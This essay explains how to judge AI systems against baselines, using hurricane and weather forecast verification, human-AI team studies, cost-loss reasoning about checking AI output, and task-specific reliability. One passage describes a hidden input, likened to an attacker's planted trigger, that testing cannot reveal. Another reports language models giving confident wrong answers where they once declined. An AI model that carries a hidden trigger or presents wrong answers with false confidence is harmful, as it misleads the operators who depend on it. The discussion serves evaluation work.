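| | Days ahead | Official forecast | DeepMind | Simple baseline | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track | 3 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 293.5 | 103 |
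| | 5 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 428.8 | 59 |
| Eastern Pacific track | 3 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 230.9 | 87 |
| | 5 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 403.7 | 49 |
| Atlantic intensity | 3 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 31.0 | 104 |
| | 5 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 37.3 | 59 |
| Eastern Pacific intensity | 3 | 10.5 | 12.9 | 19.3 | 87 |
| | 5 | 14.2 | 16.7 | 24.3 | 49 |

DeepMind's model had smaller errors than the official forecast at most lead times for track, but not for intensity. In the center's final figures for the Atlantic, the model's intensity errors were smaller at only three of the eight lead times and tied at one. In the eastern Pacific, they were larger at all eight. *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), from the Miami television station Local 10, reports that the model's intensity forecasts were better than the center's at most lead times, which doesn't match these figures.

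The human forecasters' skill also depends on the baseline. Their three-day Atlantic track forecasts had 72 per cent skill against CLIPER5, 7 per cent against HCCA (which blends several models and corrects for their past biases), and −22 per cent against DeepMind's model. Some critics have urged the center to use a blend of models as its standard baseline, arguing that the simple models are poor measures of how difficult the storms were to forecast. The center replied with an unpublished study of 1990–2009, in which CLIPER5's errors accounted for 67 per cent of the year-to-year variance in official track errors one day ahead and 23 per cent five days ahead. Cangialosi and colleagues consider the simple baselines suitable, if imperfect, for judging a whole season, but probably less useful for a single storm.

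The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts also ran an AI model in 2025. According to Local 10, its track errors were smaller than those of the official forecast across the Atlantic and Pacific, but its intensity forecasts had no skill against the simple baseline. The model was trained on a reconstruction of past weather too coarse to capture a hurricane's strongest winds, and it usually weakened storms too soon. DeepMind's developers avoided this problem by including recorded hurricane intensities in the training data. The failure isn't unique to AI, since the European centre's conventional model, which calculates the weather from physical equations, also had little or no skill on intensity. But a forecaster who had seen only the AI model's track errors would have had no warning that its intensity forecasts were poor.

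### How 2026 has gone

DeepMind's lead in forecasting storm tracks has grown. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane center, compiled forecast errors for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, by his figures, the model's track forecasts were up to 30 per cent more accurate than the official ones five days ahead. The two were about equally accurate on intensity, and HCCA was more accurate than either. In mid-October, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reported that the model still led in track forecasting in both oceans.

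In August the European centre introduced a correction to its AI model, which had been forecasting hurricanes as too weak. In tests on the 2025 storms, the correction cut the intensity error to about a third of its previous size. It applied only to the version that produces a single forecast. The version forecasters mostly use, which produces many forecasts to show the range of possibilities, still made hurricanes too weak. An operator who heard that the developers had fixed the model would have needed to know which version they had fixed.

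The season's best-known success was the forecast of Hurricane Isaias, which struck Destin, Florida, on 9 October. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the main American and European physics-based systems put landfall too far west and at least a day late. That is impressive, but it is only one storm. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists ten named storms in the Atlantic, of which only Isaias became a hurricane. The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes, by NOAA's count in Commander (2026), *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*, so most of the evidence on strong storms in 2026 comes from there. Franklin's figures are also preliminary. The center published its final figures for 2025 the following March.

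### The operator unaided

When operators decide whether to rely on a system, the most useful baseline is how well they would do without it. In 1889 Clayton, a contemporary of Finley, argued that forecasts are worth having only if they succeed more often than statements of well-known facts about the local climate, since everyone ought to know the climate where they live. Two years later he asked how much a forecast adds to what an average person can tell from the sky.

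The best test of this idea comes from experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared results using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. People with an AI system did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or the AI system alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

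When the people alone did better than the AI system alone, the combination did better than either (0.46), but when the AI system alone did better, the combination fell well short of it (−0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI system was right 73 per cent of the time on two different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | AI's skill against people alone |
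|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 40% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | −42% |

Comparing the system with unaided people is a good guide to whether to rely on it for the hotel reviews, but a poor one for the birds. On the reviews, the system has positive skill, and people would have scored 73 per cent instead of 69 if they had accepted all its answers. On the birds, it has negative skill, but people would have scored 81 per cent instead of 90 if they had ignored it.

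The bird result is possible because a system that is worse on average can still be right where a person is wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, at least one of them would have been right on about 95 per cent of the birds. People reached 90 per cent, so they must have been good at choosing between the two answers. The equivalent ceiling for the reviews is about 88 per cent, but people reached only 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the system's answer. Some participants had also seen descriptions of the system's accuracy on each type of case, which may have helped.

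So the system should be compared with the unaided operator, but a single comparison across a whole task is too coarse. Operators need to know how the system's performance compares with their own on the kind of case they are handling.

The averages warrant caution. The experiments weren't designed to compare stronger and weaker systems, so other differences between them may explain part of the pattern. Using whichever did better in each experiment as the baseline also favours the baseline slightly, because luck partly determines which did better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also points out that the review found no overall effect in either direction in studies from 2022–23.

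A much larger update covers experiments with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read 420 papers, and checked the agents' work only on small samples. Overall, people with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.35). This time, people gained much from the AI system only when it was stronger than they were, so the bird result may be less typical of newer systems.

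Both analyses suggest that operators lose accuracy by deciding case by case whether to overrule a stronger system. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. On average, people and AI together did better in these experiments than either did alone, but there were too few experiments to be sure. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results, though again the researchers didn't test whether the division caused the improvement.

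The hurricane figures show a similar pattern. Forecasters had DeepMind's model and many others in front of them when they made the official forecast, so it isn't an unaided human forecast. Their three-day forecasts of Atlantic tracks would have been more accurate if they had copied DeepMind's. But they had no way of knowing that in the model's first season, and copying its intensity forecasts in the eastern Pacific that season would have made theirs less accurate.

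A manager may need a different baseline from the operator's. To decide whether to keep a person in the process, the manager should check whether a person using the system does better than the system alone. This baseline doesn't apply where law, ethics or safety requires a person to decide.

### When nobody has measured the operator

Few operators know how often they would be right without the system. Experimenters find out by having some people work without it. An operator could do something similar by choosing some jobs at random, doing them before looking at the system's output, and later recording which answer was right.

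This comparison takes time, but large differences show up quickly. If an operator succeeds at 80% of a certain kind of job and the system at 25%, 20 jobs done both ways will almost certainly show which is better. If the figures are 75% and 79%, it could take around 900 jobs each to be reasonably sure. But when the two are that close, the operator loses little accuracy by choosing the wrong one.

A baseline that changes over time is harder to deal with. Errors in official hurricane track forecasts for one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75 per cent in the past couple of decades. A new model that is much more accurate than the forecasters of 2005 might be no help to those of 2026. The hurricane center can avoid this problem by running the same simple model on every season's storms, but an operator's unaided accuracy can't be held fixed in the same way.

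A system's skill score can also rise because the operator gets worse. Suppose someone who monitors training runs is right 85% of the time and the system is right 79% of the time, so the system's skill is −40%. If the operator hands over the work anyway, gets out of practice and slips to 70%, the system's skill rises to 30% even though the system hasn't changed. Vaccaro and colleagues say their estimates don't establish how working with AI affects people's skills in the long run.

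I would not conclude that the comparison is useless, only that it needs repeating.

### What an error costs

Users need a forecast to be steady as well as accurate. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors than the official forecast, but its predicted track jumped back and forth from one run to the next, while the official forecast moved steadily east. According to Local 10, the hurricane center accepts some loss of accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials who order evacuations can't reverse them every six hours.

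The same forecast can also be more useful to some people than to others. The German meteorologist Köppen observed in 1893 that even very successful storm warnings might be useless to someone who could have predicted the bad weather without them. Nichols, another contributor to the debate over Finley, pointed out in 1890 that a small chance of a tornado may justify a warning when the same chance of ordinary rain does not, because more is at stake.

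Meteorologists now express this with the cost-loss model. Suppose that protecting against bad weather costs *C*, and that being caught unprotected costs *L*. If the chance of bad weather is *p*, going without protection costs *p* × *L* on average. It is therefore worth protecting when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or in other words when

*p* > *C* / *L*

By this test, Finley's forecasts had value for some people despite their negative skill against "no tornado". For someone who would lose ten times as much from a tornado in the district as protection costs, never protecting over the 2,803 occasions would cost as much as 51 tornado losses, and always protecting as much as 280. Acting on Finley's forecasts would cost 33, with 10 for the 100 precautions and 23 for the missed tornadoes. If protection cost half as much as the loss, acting on the forecasts would cost 73, and never protecting would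 be better. The forecasts help anyone whose ratio of cost to loss is between about 0.9% and 28%, which are the frequencies of tornadoes after his forecasts of "no tornado" and "tornado".

For an operator using an AI system, the precaution is to check its output. Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and catches every error, and a missed error wastes 60 minutes more than one caught straight away. Checking saves time on average whenever the chance of an error is above 5/60, or 8.3%.

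OpenAI's agents fail at an estimated 21 per cent of monitoring jobs. If each undetected failure loses an hour, accepting their work unchecked would lose 12.6 minutes per job on average, while checking takes 5 minutes. The operator should therefore check every job, even if the agents are better at monitoring than the operator is.

Better information about where the errors are would save time. Suppose a system makes errors in 15% of its outputs, and checking 1,000 outputs takes 5,000 minutes. If the operator can tell that half of the outputs have a 3% chance of error and the other half 27%, it makes sense to check only the second half. This takes 2,500 minutes and lets through about 15 errors, which add another 900 minutes, for a total of 3,400.

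Calibration matters most near the threshold. The system in section 2 was wrong on 20% of the answers it gave 90% confidence, not 10%. An operator with a threshold of 8.3% would check those answers either way, because both error rates are above it. But if a missed error wastes 35 minutes, the threshold is 14.3%. An operator who believed the stated confidence would then skip the 5-minute check and lose an average of 7 minutes per answer to missed errors.

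Real checks also miss errors. A check that catches only half of them prevents half as much loss, so the threshold doubles to 16.7%. An operator with automation bias may therefore spend time on checks that are too superficial to be worth it. In that case, checking more thoroughly would help more than checking more often.

Sometimes the operator should do the job without the system because checking its work takes too long. If the job takes 30 minutes by hand, an agent that fails three times in four can still save time. With a reliable 5-minute check, the operator spends 5 minutes on each job and another 30 on the three-quarters that fail, an average of 27.5 minutes. If the check takes 15 minutes, the average is 37.5 minutes and doing the job by hand is quicker, even though the agent's skill relative to the operator is the same.

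Two operators can therefore be right to treat the same system differently. Suppose its output is wrong 15% of the time and takes either operator 5 minutes to check. One is preparing figures for a customer and would lose 60 minutes to a missed error. Without checking, this operator would lose an average of 9 minutes per output, so they should check. The other is making rough notes for their own use and would lose 20 minutes to a missed error. That averages 3 minutes per output, so this operator should accept the output unchecked. If the developer advised both to check everything, the second operator would waste an average of 2 minutes per output, and if it advised both to trust the system, the first would waste 4. The developer can tell both operators the error rate, but each has to work out how much time they would lose to a missed error.

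## Task regions: why one overall figure misleads

An operator who knows how often a system is right, and how often they would be right without it, may still use it badly because both figures are averages. The system may be much better than the operator on some cases and much worse on others.

### Two regions with one average

Suppose a system reports 80% confidence in every answer. It is right 95% of the time in region A and 65% of the time in region B, and the two regions are equally common. The operator, working alone, is right 80% of the time in both.

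The system is right 80% of the time overall, so its reliability diagram has a single point exactly on the diagonal. Its skill against the operator is zero. A manager with only these figures would conclude that it doesn't matter who does the work. But over 1,000 cases, the choice of when to accept the system's answers makes a large difference:

| The operator accepts answers in | Right in A (of 500) | Right in B (of 500) | Overall |
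|---|---|---|---|
| Both regions | 475 | 325 | 80% |
| Neither region | 400 | 400 | 80% |
| A only | 475 | 400 | 87.5% |
| B only | 400 | 325 | 72.5% |

Using the system only in A cuts the errors from 200 to 125, although neither the system nor the operator has improved. The system's skill is 75% in A and −75% in B, and these cancel when the regions are pooled.

Encouraging or warning operators in general terms can't achieve this, because an operator who accepts the same share of answers in both regions will be right 80% of the time, whatever that share is. The gain also depends on the operator recognising the region. If they mistake one region for the other one time in ten, overall accuracy falls from 87.5% to 86%, and if they can only guess the region, it falls to 80%.

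### Skill that comes from pooling

Pooling can also make a system appear to have skill when it has none. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagine two islands where forecasters can do no better than state how often each kind of weather occurs on each island. Suppose the temperature is above zero on 80% of days on one island and 20% on the other, and a forecaster states those figures every day. The Brier score is 0.16 on both islands. If the scorer pools the islands, the base rate is 50%, which gives a baseline score of 0.25, and the forecaster appears to have 36% skill.

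Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days of forecasts on such islands. As they moved the islands' average temperatures further apart, three standard measures of skill rose, although the forecasts were still random draws from each island's usual weather. The cause was the pooled baseline, which nobody living on either island would use.

They found the same effect in real forecasts of rain in the United States for January and February from 1979 to 2003. They used the score Gilbert devised for Finley's tornado forecasts, now called the equitable threat score. For more than 5 mm of rain in a day, the pooled score was about 0.415. When they sorted places into six groups by how often such rain fell and scored each group separately, the average was about 0.28. The forecasts scored best in the south-east and along the west coast, where heavy rain was common, and those places counted most in the pooled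 score. Someone in the north-western Great Plains who relied on the pooled score would have expected much better forecasts than they got.

The same thing can happen with an AI system's confidence scores. Suppose the system in the two-region example now states 95% confidence for every answer in A and 65% for every answer in B. Its overall AUROC of 0.73 looks respectable, but the AUROC within each region is 0.5 because the scores there are all the same. The scores help an operator who can't tell the regions apart, but add nothing for one who can and already knows the success rates.

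Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each group separately and, if someone needs a single number, averaging those scores. They also advise running a forecast with no skill through the calculation to check that it scores zero. A developer could run this check with a dummy system that states only the average success rate for each type of task.

### Record-breaking weather

In recent tests of AI weather models, the overall figures and the figures for the most dangerous weather supported opposite conclusions. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared HRES, a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with three AI models: GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei, and Fuxi from a team in Shanghai. The AI models learned from a reconstruction of the world's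 weather since 1979.

Over land in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi had smaller average temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, though Pangu-Weather did not. All three AI models beat HRES on wind speed at nearly every lead time.

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the temperature or wind broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and calendar month. The 2020 data contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. For all three, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model at almost all lead times. The gap was widest for the shortest forecasts and narrowed beyond five days. The results for 2018 were similar.

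Records barely affect the overall average because they are rare. Heat records made up less than 0.1 per cent of the combinations of place and time in the 2020 data, so a model could do very badly on all of them and still beat other models on the overall average. The counts also exaggerate the evidence, since one heatwave can break records at hundreds of neighbouring points.

The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. They forecast heat records as too cool and cold records as too warm, as if their forecasts for each place had a soft limit near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES also underestimated heat and wind records, but much less, and its errors on cold records hardly grew with the margin. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because physical equations still apply in unprecedented weather, while the AI models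 in effect interpolate between past patterns. There are exceptions. GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, perhaps because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

The AI models tended to make these errors on the same records, so a forecaster who checks one model against another gains little reassurance when they agree.

"Extreme weather" would also be too broad a region. Earlier researchers often defined it as roughly the most extreme 5 per cent of cases, and in some of those tests the AI models did better than the physics-based ones. A reader of those results would have had good reason to trust the AI models in a bad storm, but would have been wrong to trust them in an unprecedented one.

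*Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) quotes Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher who wasn't involved in the study, as calling the three models an "older generation". Newer models produce a range of possible outcomes and may capture extremes better. Zhang and colleagues predict, but have not shown, that these models will have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same historical data.

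### The forecaster's dilemma

Zhang and colleagues selected their cases by what happened, which can make a comparison unfair. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that an extreme outcome usually depends partly on chance, which no forecaster could have foreseen. On days chosen because they turned out extreme, even the best possible forecast will therefore tend to be less extreme than the outcome. A forecaster who always exaggerates will miss by less and may look better.

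They demonstrate this with a simulation in which each outcome is a predictable part plus an unpredictable part. Two forecasters know the predictable part. The honest one states it, and the exaggerating one always adds 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes to it.

| Forecaster | Average error, all cases | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Exaggerating | 2.51 | 1.16 |

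The exaggerating forecaster is almost four times as inaccurate overall but scores better on the extreme cases. If people judge forecasters only after disasters, forecasters benefit from always predicting disaster. Lerch and colleagues mention the earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009. A court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter after they had failed to warn the public, and Italy's Supreme Court made the scientists' acquittal final only in 2015. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives an everyday example, in which a shop runs out of strawberries by midday and everyone then asks whether the forecaster predicted it.

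The remedy is to group cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. The temperature will average about 35 degrees on days when the honest forecaster predicts 35, but well below that on days when the exaggerating forecaster does.

Zhang and colleagues ran such a check on the cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast adapted for daily use had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. There were far fewer of these cases, but HRES was still more accurate. It also raised fewer false alarms than GraphCast for the same share of records caught. So the dilemma doesn't explain their result.

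The check also gives forecasters a region they can use. They can't know beforehand that tomorrow will break a record, but they can see when both models forecast one and then give more weight to HRES. The dangerous days are those when a record is coming and the AI model doesn't forecast it, because a forecaster with only that model can't tell that they are in the region where it does badly. Zhang and colleagues recommend running both kinds of model in parallel.

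Advice about AI systems often describes task regions by their outcome. An operator can't follow "Don't rely on the assistant when it invents a source" without already knowing whether the source exists. If tests show that the assistant does badly on older court cases, "Check every citation in answers about those cases" is advice an operator can follow. Incident reviews can mislead in the same way as disaster reviews. If a company compares two code-reviewing tools only on releases that turned out to contain a serious bug, a tool that flags every change will look better.

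### How seasonal forecasters report competence by region

Seasonal forecasts give the chance that the coming three months will be warmer, colder, wetter or drier than usual. Their quality varies so much from place to place that a single grade would be meaningless. A British government report included the question of how good seasonal forecasts are on a scale of 1 to 5. Weisheimer and Palmer (2014) answered it in *On the reliability of seasonal climate forecasts* with a separate grade for each region, season and kind of weather.

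They used the European centre's seasonal forecasting system of the time to produce forecasts for every year from 1981 to 2010, using only information available at the start of each season. They divided the land into 21 regions. For each region, they looked at forecasts that a summer or winter would be among the coldest, warmest, driest or wettest third. They drew a reliability diagram for each combination of region, season and outcome, and fitted a straight line through its points. A slope of 1 means the observed frequency rises in step with the stated probability, and a slope of 0 means it doesn't rise at all. They also calculated a range of plausible slopes by resampling the data 1,000 times.

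| Grade | Range of plausible slopes | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Includes 1, and lies wholly where forecasts beat the long-run average | Perfect | Warm December–February, Sahel |
| 4 | At least 0.5 throughout, but excludes 1 | Still very useful | Wet June–August, East Africa |
| 3 | Above 0, but too low or too uncertain for a 4 | Marginally useful | Dry December–February, West Africa |
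| 2 | Includes 0 | Not useful | Dry June–August, southern Europe |
| 1 | Negative | Dangerously useless | Dry June–August, northern Europe |

A negative slope means dry summers occurred less often when the system gave them a higher probability. A farmer in northern Europe who chose crops by these forecasts would have done worse than one who ignored them.

The system's forecasts for northern Europe got a 5 for cold summers, a 3 for warm summers and a 1 for dry summers. A task region therefore has to specify the kind of weather as well as the place and season. The most common grade was 4 for temperature and 3 for rainfall, and no temperature forecast got a 1. Similarly, Barnston (2010) found that another institute's seasonal forecasts were generally more skilful for temperature than for rain, and that their skill for temperature depended less on place and season.

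The grades depend on how reliable a system's forecasts are, not on how often they are bold. A system that usually forecasts the long-run average can earn a 5 if users can trust its rare departures from that average, even though its overall skill score would be close to zero. Weisheimer and Palmer argue that such a system would never lead anyone into a bad decision.

A region with little data can get a 5 rather than a 4 because its range of plausible slopes is wide, and so more likely to include 1. More data could narrow the range and lower the grade to 4 without any change in the forecasts. Luck has probably also put some combinations in the wrong grade, because there are 168 of them and the ranges cover only 75 per cent of the resampled slopes.

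Forecasting centres show users this kind of information in several ways. The Met Office prepares a reliability diagram for each forecast region and type of event. The US Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation* gives the 30-year average as a common baseline. The center's seasonal maps use the label "equal chances" for areas where forecasters see no reason to depart from that average, so below-normal, near-normal and above-normal conditions each have a one-third chance. Some other maps use a skill mask, which blanks out places where past forecasts had little or no skill, whatever the model predicts for the coming season.

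An "equal chances" label describes one season and still gives users a probability to plan with, while a mask describes the past record and stops users from reading meaning into a pattern that is probably noise. A developer could likewise hide an AI system's confidence scores for types of request on which those scores have not distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

AI models need such maps as much as the older systems do, especially when people use them for new purposes. DeepMind built its GenCast model to forecast up to 15 days ahead, but *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model* describes researchers running it over whole seasons. In one configuration, its temperature forecasts lay close to the line on the reliability diagram that marks no improvement over the long-run average.

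### Uneven competence in language models

Weather forecasters can draw their regions on a map, but users of language models have no such map and often judge by difficulty instead. In 2024 Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that difficulty is a poor guide, because a model that solves hard problems can still fail on easy ones. They compared older and newer versions of several model families and found that the newer ones were more accurate overall, but that users could not count on correct answers even on the easiest problems. The newer models were also less likely to decline to answer, and gave plausible wrong answers instead. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, describe the finding as larger, more instructable models becoming less reliable and "confidently wrong".

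Those models are now several generations old, and their successors can do far more. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate models' time horizons for the evaluation organisation METR. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours by November 2026, when they were measured on a newer and harder set of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer agents are also better calibrated. But a time horizon pools results from different kinds of task. Someone who gives a 27-hour task to a model with a 27-hour time horizon knows that it has about an even chance of success on tasks of that length, but not whether it usually fails at this kind of task.

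OpenAI's figures for its own agents suggest that the kind of task can matter much more than its length. In October 2026 the agents' success rate was 11 percentage points lower on tasks of four to eight hours than on tasks of two to four hours. The gap between monitoring training runs (79 per cent) and writing serving code (25 per cent) was 54 points. The comparison is rough, because the figures cover different periods and these two kinds of task may be among the most extreme. Still, a researcher would probably learn more about when to rely on the agents from sorting tasks by kind than from sorting them by length.

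The name of a region affects how people use the figure. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported the lower figure, 25 per cent, under a headline saying that the agents stumble on "core software engineering". OpenAI's estimate was for inference and serving code, a specialised part of software engineering. A manager who read only the headline might stop people using the agents for ordinary programming, where the estimate doesn't apply.

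Even an accurately named region can contain something that the tests did not. Shakhovska and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models that are identical except that one gives weight to an input that is zero in every test case. Both get the same accuracy, calibration and score on any other measure of their answers. When the input is no longer zero, only that model's answers change. The researchers compare the input to a hidden trigger planted by an attacker, or a sensor that becomes active only in an emergency. Further testing on the same kind of cases would never reveal the difference, so they recommend also examining how the model arrives at its answers. An operator who uses a commercial model over the internet often cannot do that.

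### How fine the regions should be

Smaller regions can fit a system's strengths more closely, but each one contains fewer test cases. Suppose a developer has 1,000 test cases for the system in the two-region example. With 500 cases in each region, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 2 percentage points for the region with a 95% success rate and about 4 for the region with a 65% success rate. If the developer divides the cases into 50 regions of 20, a true success rate of 65% could easily appear as 50% or 80%.

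The errors then lead to bad advice. In a region where the true rate is 65%, the system has about a 12% chance of getting at least 16 of 20 answers right, and so appearing as good as the operator. If 25 of the 50 regions are like this, about three will look safe when they aren't. Algorithms that search a system's record for regions have the same problem, because they can try thousands of ways to divide the record.

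Hamill and Juras stopped at six groups in their study of rain because dividing the places further made no appreciable difference to the score. The same rule is sensible for AI systems. Regions also don't need to be separated if the operator should do the same thing in each. Suppose an operator who is right 80% of the time must choose between their own answer and the system's, without checking the system's. They should accept the system's answer whether it is right 90% or 95% of the time. They should also accept it at 85%, but not at 75%, so those regions need to be separated, although a wrong choice does less harm when the system and the operator are this close in accuracy.

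A developer can learn more from the same data by letting regions overlap. A system is multicalibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies both overall and within each of many groups, which may overlap. The system that states 80% everywhere is calibrated overall but not within A or B. If it stated 95% in A and 65% in B, it would be calibrated within both, but it might still be overconfident on long tasks or requests in Spanish.

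Suppose the developer sorts 10,000 cases by subject, length, language and type of user, with five equal classes in each. This gives 20 groups to check, each with 2,000 cases. An ordinary grid would treat every combination of classes as a separate region, giving 625 cells with an average of 16 cases each. But multicalibration on the 20 groups doesn't guarantee calibration on a particular combination, such as long legal questions in Spanish.

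### When the person has information the system lacks

Some organisations use software to assign each case to a person or an AI system. Online platforms, for example, often let a model remove obviously prohibited posts and send ambiguous ones to a moderator. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) work out what information such software needs. They assume that the person and the model are each calibrated within some set of groups, which may be coarse or fine, and that the software estimates the person's chance of being right and compares it with the model's confidence.

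They prove that the software makes the best possible assignments if and only if its own groups are fine enough to separate the cases where the person is more likely to be right from those where the model is. In the two-region example, it only has to distinguish A from B. It doesn't need the exact success rates or any finer distinction within a region.

The requirement is harder to meet the more expert the person is. A specialist may do better than the model on dozens of rare conditions scattered among common ones, and the software has to identify each of them. In the extreme case, it would need so much information about the specialist's judgement that it could make the predictions itself, leaving no reason to involve the specialist.

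The software also does worse when the person has information that the software can't observe. Suppose a model is right in 75% of medical cases of a certain kind. In half of these cases, the doctor knows something about the patient that isn't in the records, and is right 95% of the time. In the other half, the doctor is right 45% of the time. The software can't distinguish the two halves, so it can estimate only that the doctor is right 70% of the time overall. It therefore gives every case to the model, and 75% of the decisions are right. If it could send the doctor only the cases where the doctor has the extra information, 85% would be right.

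More test cases would not recover those ten percentage points, because the software would still be given the same records. Combining the doctor's answer with the model's, instead of choosing between them, uses some of the hidden information. But Nalisnick and colleagues show that the usual ways of combining answers lose part of what the person knows, because they use the person's answer but not the finer judgement behind it.

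The doctor could close the gap without any software if they knew that the model is right 75% of the time on this kind of case, and could recognise when their own knowledge of the patient gives them a better chance of being right. This is the best argument for giving operators the figures for each region and letting them decide. But this is difficult for operators. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people working with a system stronger than themselves usually did worse than the system alone.

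## What the public understands from a forecast

An accurate figure for the right task region is no use to an operator who misunderstands it. Researchers have repeatedly asked people in the United States and elsewhere what they think a chance of rain means.

### A 30 per cent chance of what?

The US National Weather Service defines the chance of rain as the likelihood that a measurable amount will fall at any given point in the forecast area during a stated period. Early surveys found that many people didn't know this, and some meteorologists concluded that the public couldn't cope with probabilities. Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, suspected a different cause. They gave 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, mostly students, a questionnaire that asked separately about the event being forecast and its probability.

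Only 39 per cent knew that a 30 per cent forecast refers to rain at a particular point, while 56 per cent thought it meant rain somewhere in the area. Leaving out the number would not have cleared up the confusion, because 28 per cent chose the right event when the forecast said "precipitation is likely today". People understood the probability itself much better, with 65 per cent answering one question about it correctly and 90 per cent another.

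The chance of rain somewhere in an area can be much higher than the chance at any one point in it. If four towns in an area each have a 30% chance of rain, and rain in one is unrelated to rain in the others, the chance of rain in at least one of them is 76%. Showers in neighbouring towns are usually related, so the real gap would be smaller.

Experts also mix up the two, giving the answer that Murphy and colleagues marked wrong. In *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty for Service Providers*, an article for the World Meteorological Organization, Gill (2008) explains a 30 per cent forecast as a 3-in-10 chance of rain somewhere in the city. *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* (Ripberger, Bell and colleagues, 2020), a review of 327 studies, also describes the generally accepted meaning as rain "somewhere in the forecast area".

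Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in public places in five cities what such a forecast means. They offered three readings: rain in 30 per cent of the region, rain for 30 per cent of the time, or rain on 30 per cent of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists intend the third. About two-thirds of respondents in New York chose it, but only a fifth to a third did in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, where the most common choice in each city was "30 per cent of the time". One person in Milan called the third reading "most absurd". Several people in New York and Berlin thought the forecast meant that three in ten meteorologists expected rain.

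Gigerenzer and colleagues blame misunderstandings of forecasts on a missing reference class, the set of cases a percentage refers to. They describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30 to 50 per cent chance of a sexual problem. The psychiatrist meant that three to five patients in ten would have one. Many patients thought they would have a problem in 30 to 50 per cent of their sexual encounters. Neither side noticed the misunderstanding until the psychiatrist changed the wording.

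People who had lived with rain probabilities for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the right reading (the correlation was 0.2). An operator may similarly see an AI system's scores every day for a year without learning what they measure. Official explanations could add to the confusion about rain probabilities. The Dutch weather service's website described a chance of 30 to 70 per cent both as "possible" and as rain "in some places".

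The wording of the surveys caused part of the apparent confusion. In *Not as gloomy as we thought*, Juanchich and Sirota (2018) found that people rated the correct answer, "30% of the days like tomorrow", as harder to understand than any of the wrong ones. When the researchers changed it to rain in 30 per cent of "the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts", 67 per cent of those who picked one of the listed readings got it right, up from 53 per cent in an earlier survey. On a second question, 73 per cent of participants recognised that it might not rain at all.

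A misreading doesn't always lead to a different decision. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked how high the chance of rain had to be before people would take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 56 per cent among those who chose the "days" reading, 54 per cent for "time" and 51 per cent for "region". The misreading mattered more in experiments by the psychologist Susan Joslyn, described in Live Science's *Rainy Weather Forecasts Misunderstood by Many*. Students who misread the forecast were more likely to say they would wear a jacket or bring an umbrella, apparently because they thought rain was certain. Students made fewer mistakes when the forecast also gave the chance of no rain.

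### Ninety per cent of what?

The statement "This system is 90% accurate" is incomplete in the same way as the rain forecast, because it leaves out which cases the developer tested and what counted as correct.

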